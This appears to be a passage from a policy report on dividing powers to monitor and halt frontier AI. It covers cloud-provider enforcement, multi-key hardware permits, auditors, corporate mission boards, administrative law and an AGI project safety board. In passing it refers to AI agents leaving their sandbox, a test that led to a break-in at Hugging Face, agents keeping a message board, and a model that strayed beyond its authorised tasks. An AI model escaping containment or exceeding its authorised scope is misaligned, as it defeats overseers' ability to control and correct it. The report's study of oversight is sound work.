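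If five companies each submitted six models a year and the agency could finish only 20 reviews in time, ten models would reach the public without a completed review. A company could make a missed review more likely by submitting its model when the agency was busiest. If the law instead kept every model off the market until its review was finished, the same shortage would delay ten models that might all be safe. Congress could reduce either problem by giving the agency more staff, but it would still have to decide whether a company must wait when a review is late.

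None of these bills has passed. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he could veto the bills.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

Nearly all of these designs leave the developer to carry out an order to stop. Cloud companies could do it instead when a model runs on their machines. An early proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024), would have cloud providers keep records of large AI projects, verify some of what customers tell them, enforce rules by limiting or ending service, and secure their own systems against theft.

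A provider can learn a lot about how a customer uses its chips without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while the chips used to answer users' questions are busier when demand is higher. The provider also knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the total computation. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second would take about 145 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The provider could report the project to a regulator well before then.

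These records show little about what a model is doing, so a provider would be a poor judge of risk. It would mainly be useful for reporting unregistered developers to the regulator and cutting off a developer who refused a lawful order.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made cloud providers monitor certain customers and required developers to build a full shutdown capability into their models, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). US federal officials began to draft record-keeping rules under a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

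Developers could avoid a cloud provider's scrutiny by dividing their work. If a company split a run of 10²⁶ calculations equally between four providers, each would see only a quarter of it. A regulator that received all four records could add them together, but it would then have detailed information about every large AI project in the country, and customers would have to trust it with their commercial secrets.

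Ownership is a more serious difficulty. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the supplier and the customer are the same company. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to AI developers in which they have invested, and both also build models. A cloud company might be slow to shut down a profitable partner or quick to report a competitor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. That would make the provider a more independent enforcer, but it would also break up some of the largest companies in the world. The framework does not yet define an AI company.

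A cloud company that cut off a criminal could also disconnect a hospital using the same model on the same machines. Regulators would therefore need a way to limit an order to one training run or one group of agents. The company would also need legal protection when it followed an order in good faith, and a duty to ignore informal pressure from officials.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, including Heim, describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another's large AI projects. These go beyond the cloud provider's own records to include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or somebody tampered with it, another might still reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these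 tools or use them to concentrate power, and that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

### Several keys for the hardware

Engineers could also build something like Bostrom's foreign-held off switches into the chips. A chip might need a new digital permit every day to keep working on a very large project, and a minimum number of parties would have to sign each permit.

The number of required signatures determines how easily the parties can stop a system. If *k* of *n* parties must sign to keep it running, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it by refusing. With five parties, it takes three refusals to stop the system if three signatures are required, two if four are required, and one if all five are required. If a permit instead takes several signatures to revoke, the system keeps running while the parties disagree.

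The length of a permit determines how quickly the parties can stop a system by refusing to renew it. If permits last 24 hours, a system might run for almost a day after enough parties refuse. One-hour permits would be much safer during a break-in, but a failed network connection could then stop thousands of harmless projects. An emergency signal might end a permit early, though a hacker would have a strong reason to forge that signal.

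Giving keys to several parties doesn't guarantee that they will decide independently. One manufacturer may write the software that checks the signatures and could add a backdoor. Allies may all follow the United States, while a rival with a key could threaten to stop a safe project unless it got something in return. Chips already in use have no such locks, and some buyers would prefer a supplier that didn't install them. This method would suit very large projects that governments had agreed to control jointly better than ordinary commercial computing.

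The key holders would also need evidence to decide whether to sign a permit. A foreign government that saw only an encrypted request for another day's permit would have to guess. Hardware controls therefore depend on auditors or inspectors to judge whether the request should be granted.

### The designs compared

| Design | Observes | Judges | Orders a stop | Carries it out | Reviews | Main cost | Likely failure |
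|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Evaluators and developer | Both | Developer | Developer | Developer, and the public if evaluators can publish | Scarce experts | Evaluators grow too close to the company |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Private auditors | Auditors | Developer, or a regulator with its own powers | Developer | A supervisor of auditors | Deep access and a new profession | Companies shop for lenient auditors |
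| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers and verifiers | Developers and verifiers | Developer | Developer | State, mainly of evaluators' quality | Training evaluators | Nobody acts on the findings |
| FINRA-style body | Its inspectors | Its officers | Its officers | Developer | Federal agency and courts | Members' fees | Capture by a few large members |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Developer | Courts | A much larger testing agency | Political pressure on tests and orders |
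| MONITOR Act | Verifiers | Verifiers and regulator | Regulator, by withholding approval | Developer | Courts | Delayed releases | Long queues and lobbying |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Verifiers and regulator | Government, through its shutdown power | Developer | Courts | Verifiers' fees | Good frameworks that companies don't follow |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators paid by companies | Evaluators and Commerce Department | Federal judge | Developer | Higher courts | Slow decisions | A danger falls below the threshold |
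| Cloud enforcement | Cloud provider, for computing use | Regulator | Regulator | Cloud provider | Courts | Customers' privacy | Provider shares the developer's interests |
| Hardware with several keys | Auditors or inspectors | Key holders | Enough key holders together | The chips | An agreed panel | New chips and lost sales | Deadlock, or a hidden way around the keys |

The SAFE AI Act and a FINRA-style body require the fewest handovers before an AI system can be stopped, but they also give the most power to one organisation. Anthropic's draft requires the most handovers. This protects companies from an official acting in anger, but could leave the public unprotected for days. Letting the official order a short emergency stop before a judge hears the case would reduce that delay without making the official's decision final.

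Embedded evaluators can start soonest, because a company can admit them without waiting for Congress, but they also depend most on the company's consent. A law could require companies to admit them, but officials would then have to decide who qualified as an evaluator, which would bring back the danger of political control.

The developer carries out the stop in eight of the ten designs. An order from a judge or minister will usually be enough, since few executives would risk prison or ruinous fines to keep a model running. But it will not work if the developer has lost control of its own agents, or if an employee with the right password disobeys. A cloud provider or a set of hardware keys could stop the system in those cases, but only on machines they control. Using either as a backup would be less intrusive than giving it daily control over AI development.

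## Dividing the powers inside a company or a government

Most proposals for dividing oversight bring in an outsider, such as an auditor, a regulator or a cloud provider. An organisation that keeps control of its AI can also divide monitoring and intervention among its own people. It might separate the staff who run a system from those who look for its dangers, or let one official halt a training run and another decide when it restarts. A simple test of such a check is whether the person at the top can dismiss the people who perform it, cut their funding or bypass them.

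### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into three "lines of defence". Operating teams are responsible for the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff set limits for those teams, watch them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to the managers they audit.

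In an AI company, the operating team might be the engineers running a cybersecurity test. Risk staff would decide in advance what behaviour must end the test, and watch for it. Internal auditors would check whether anyone had seen warning signs and how they responded. An auditor who checked how OpenAI's staff followed up on what they had seen in May 2026 might have noticed that the agents' message board was still in place.

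Risk staff are close enough to the work to stop it quickly, but they usually answer to management. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had all three lines of defence, but the officer best placed to object, the risk officer for the branch network, reported mainly to the executive who ran the network and whose sales targets had encouraged the fraud.

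OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, is a similar group of risk specialists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists. Whichever account is right, managers can usually reorganise a risk team on their own authority.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

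Internal auditors have more protection because the board can shield them from the chief executive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer might use them. Outside evaluators mostly test particular models, leaving a company's wider controls and its own use of unreleased models largely unexamined. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was among the activities that outside evaluators tend not to examine.

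The proposal has auditors work at three levels. The last column of the table applies each level to OpenAI's tests before the break-in.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | A question for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals and filters | Quickly | Would this model leave its sandbox to look for answers? |
| System | Logs, access controls, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Were the best monitors running on this test? |
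| Governance | Who decides, who must hear of a danger and who can override a rule | Slowest | Who could stop the test, and on what evidence? |

Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and can delay a release. Auditing at the other two levels costs less and suits ordinary auditors better. It might also have revealed that OpenAI's best monitors were not running on these tests.

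Audits are difficult to time because developers release a major model about every 110 days. A company that audited its models once a year would release about three more before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different schedules for different subjects, with rapid reviews when something changes.

They also favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company works with outside specialists. The company's auditors could read code and logs, while the specialists would see only what their task required. This would limit leaks, but it would also let the company decide how much evidence the specialists could check.

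The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they handle systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. It does not require internal auditors to do this work.

The proposal draws on professional standards and research about auditing, but nobody has yet shown that it would make a frontier developer safer. Internal auditors also report faults without the power to halt a model. If the board appoints the chief audit executive and approves the audit budget, the chief executive cannot dismiss or defund the auditors on his own. He can still act before they finish an audit, and these rules protect them little if he dominates the board.

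### Boards with a public mission

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how weak a board's formal power can be. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but Microsoft, other investors and staff objected. Altman returned five days later, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*).

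Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, examine the episode as a problem in the separation of powers. The nonprofit had formal authority over the business, but the business depended on employees and investors who could leave or withdraw support. The directors failed to give those groups clear and persuasive reasons for their decision, which made it look arbitrary. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body that can simply dominate another has little formal incentive to explain itself.

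They prefer many "semi-autonomous" actors, each independent enough to check the others but still open to scrutiny. In one of their examples, from the drug industry, a chief executive may have to sign off on a production manager's decision to overrule quality control. Under a similar rule at an AI company, managers could still overrule the risk team, but somebody senior would have to approve it. Dismissing a chief executive is drastic by comparison, and OpenAI's directors might have found it easier to defend delaying one product.

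Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to contest what companies do, so they also want affected groups to be able to organise and to get information from independent sources. Data cooperatives, for example, could bargain with developers over people's data and enforce the resulting contracts. Disagreement between a company's internal bodies gives outsiders more places to apply pressure, but only if it becomes public.

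Companies have often removed their own critics. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after changing owners, and Google closed an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Cohen and Suzor suggest protecting the jobs of internal critics by law or letting shareholders or independent committees appoint them. European privacy law similarly bars companies from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job.

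A contract can also create a protected board, but the owner may find a way around it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would guard the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever prevented this in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, which it could do without dismissing the board.

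### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now gives a narrower power to a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in late 2025 the committee had four members, all on the nonprofit's board, and could halt the release of a system it considered unsafe or delay the release until the company reduced a danger. Altman had left the committee in 2024.

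The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board. He may attend all the business board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Under the agreements, safety must come before financial considerations in those decisions.

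Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but the explanation leaves open whether the committee played any part. The case is therefore only weak evidence that the committee can make OpenAI hold back a product, though it does suggest that the company will sometimes do so.

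The committee's members are harder to dismiss than a risk team, because they are directors and do not work for Altman. But the committee is easier to bypass, because its best-known power is over releases and a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. The committee also relies on staff for evidence. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, which could keep such evidence from reaching it.

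State officials give the arrangement some protection that an ordinary company policy lacks, but that protection could weaken if OpenAI sells shares to the public. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was lowering the company's value. OpenAI would need their consent, so officials outside the company would at least have to consider the request.

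### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to guard its mission. The Trust has five seats for people who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

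The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. The number of these directors was to grow gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In an online discussion of the trust, the business ethicist Kingston quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that these directors had become a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk.

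The trustees cannot themselves halt a training run or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that, under the company's prospectus for investors, they can only elect and remove directors. They would first have to learn of the danger and persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss Amodei. This process could change the company's policy over months but would be too slow to stop an escaping agent. The trust has appointed directors, but those appointments do not show whether it could win a dispute with the company's leaders.

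The seven founders have a second source of control. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Founder LLC has held a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Ordinary investors share the rest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use Founder LLC's share, so Amodei does not control it alone. The arrangement begins to end if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

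The founders' share does not elect the trust's directors, but people disagree about how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. In June 2026, Fortune described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's analysis of the later filing, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If that is right, the people who might lose money from a long pause could remove the body most likely to insist on one.

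The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's control exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust therefore adds a check on management but can also weaken an ordinary one.

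### Investigators and judges in one agency

Governments often let one agency both investigate a company and decide whether it broke the law. The US Administrative Procedure Act separates the people who do these jobs. Under 5 U.S.C. 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or a factually related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators or discuss disputed facts with one side in private.

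Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department withdraw a dangerous model after a formal hearing. A government tester could describe publicly what the model had done, but could not advise the hearing officer privately. The agency could still use its experts, and the developer could respond to their evidence.

The rule has large gaps. It covers only cases in which a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. It exempts applications for initial licences, which might include approvals to release a new model. It also exempts the head of the agency, so a minister could help to direct an investigation and later decide the case. Export law exempts the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from the rule, so it did not apply to the department's June order against Anthropic.

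The US Constitution does not usually forbid combining these functions either. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor who performed abortions, and the same members planned to hold a hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held unanimously that combining the roles did not by itself deny him a fair process. It pointed out that judges may issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. Courts apply a "presumption of honesty and integrity" to officials, which a challenger can overcome by showing, for example, that an official has a financial interest in the outcome.

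A law that put AI testing and emergency orders in one department would therefore probably survive a challenge based only on this ground. These rules also mainly protect the company under investigation. If an agency wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and members of the public may not know enough to sue.

### Inspectors general, courts and the Senate

Inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from within. They can read agency records, demand documents and receive reports from whistleblowers, but they cannot order an agency to change course. Their main strength is that they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head.

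Inspectors general have failed all three parts of the test in some form. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate those who sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, and the website carrying many of their reports went offline. The defense secretary can also block some inquiries by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress.

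Federal judges are much harder to remove because they serve for life, and neither the president nor Congress can cut their salaries. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case, which is difficult when a programme is secret. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages. People watched by a secret AI system could face the same obstacle.

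Another proposal would require the Senate to approve major government uses of AI, much as it confirms judges and cabinet secretaries. Otherwise, a president could bypass Senate confirmation by giving the work of senior officials to an AI system. The president cannot dismiss senators, and their approval would come before the system was running.

The legal design would be difficult. The Constitution lets the Senate vote without the House on treaties and appointments, but software is neither a treaty nor an appointee. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress might avoid the problem by passing a separate law to authorise each major system, or by requiring a Senate-confirmed official to sign every deployment. The second option is faster, but the president could dismiss an official who refused to sign.

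Senators would also have to define a major deployment, because a president could otherwise avoid the rule by describing a new system as an update or introducing it in several small parts. They would also have to decide what happens if Congress doesn't act. Under the law on arms exports, a sale can normally go ahead unless Congress stops it. Both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed the measures. A rule that kept an AI system off until Congress approved it would be harder to evade, but it would also delay useful systems.

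### A single national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies several of these ideas to an AGI project under direct US government control. She takes no position on whether to create such a project, a question that depends partly on the danger of concentrating power. Her design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

A civilian board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of larger models and the uses of a finished model inside the project. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. Members could be appointed as they are to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president nominates and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of them from one party.

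The project would need a supermajority of the board to pass certain checkpoints. These might come before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before the model got access to more data or systems. At each one, technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If they could not make the case, the project would not proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks convincing cases may be impossible for very advanced models until the science improves, so she expects pauses.

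In an emergency, the process would start at the bottom:

1. A technician who suspects an extreme and imminent danger asks a designated colleague to halt the training run.
2. Within an hour, the technician sends the audit and risk teams a report justifying the halt.
3. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear of it within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or let training resume.

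The president could also order an immediate halt through the same designated colleague. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord. A spy or saboteur might misuse such a power at an AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but that could be too slow if a model escaped within minutes. Requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage a saboteur could do.

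A separate risk team would estimate the chance of each catastrophe at every checkpoint but would not decide whether to proceed. Otherwise, people who want a project to continue may persuade themselves that the danger is small. A 1983 National Research Council report gave a similar warning about chemical hazards but did not recommend fully separating the staff, because they might stop talking to one another. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team anyway, with frequent meetings to share information. The team would have no established method for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a determined leader could dismiss a high estimate as guesswork.

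Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check the project's safety work. Employees could also take disputes to a panel, where a representative would speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous.

The main weakness is still the president's power to dismiss and replace members. Besides the nuclear safety board, Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for appointments. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, without cause according to Hanson. Suppose the law requires four votes from the five-member AGI board to proceed, and three members are in favor and two object. The president could get the fourth vote by replacing one objector with a supporter. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss both objectors, and the remaining three could approve the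 decision on their own. Congress should therefore base the threshold on all five seats, including vacant ones.

A leader could also get around the board by relabelling a technical safety decision as a strategic one. The board would have authority only over technical safety, not the strategic use of AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no sharp line divides the two. The designated colleague is another weak point, because every emergency halt would go through that one person. Senior staff would take turns in the role, which would make it harder to keep a loyalist there permanently, but the law would also need to punish anyone who ignored a valid request.

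The table applies the test to each device.

| Check | Can the top dismiss it? | Can the top defund it? | How the top could go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and compliance staff | Usually | Usually | Overrule them |
| Internal auditors | Only through the board | Only through the board | Act before they report |
| OpenAI's committee | Not the chief executive alone | Unclear | Use a model internally without releasing it |
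| Anthropic's trust | Not the chief executive alone; founders and employees together may overrule it | Unclear | Act before the trust can change the board |
| Separate hearing officers | Harder than other staff, though their legal protection is disputed | Through the agency's budget | Let the agency's head decide the case |
| Inspectors general | Yes | In part | Ignore their advice or restrict an inquiry |
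| Courts | No | Not the judges' salaries | Keep the programme secret |
| Senate approval | No | No | Call a new system an update |
| AGI project's board | Possibly, if the president can remove members | Congress would decide | Call a safety decision strategic |

### Access and speed

Supporters of internal checks can reply that a weaker body with access to the evidence may do more good than an independent one without it. Employees see a model before outsiders do, and they know which behaviour is unusual. Internal auditors can read confidential records without a new contract for each request. The company also has less reason to withhold technical secrets from its own staff.

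OpenAI's experience supports the point about speed, since its responders stopped the tests more than a month before the outside investigators published their findings. Governments can also move information quickly internally. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a priority system for urgent intelligence cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. She proposes a similar channel for warnings about AI.

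But OpenAI's responders had also let the test continue in June, so insiders with access can still miss a danger. Insiders also risk more by giving an unwelcome warning, since their employer controls their pay and careers. Embedded evaluators would have some of the same access but work for somebody else.

A company could let insiders act quickly without leaving the final decision to their managers. An on-call engineer might be allowed to halt a test immediately, while restarting it within two days would require the chief executive's signature, with copies of the evidence sent at once to the board and the internal auditors. The chief executive could still overrule the engineer, but could not later deny that someone had raised the alarm.
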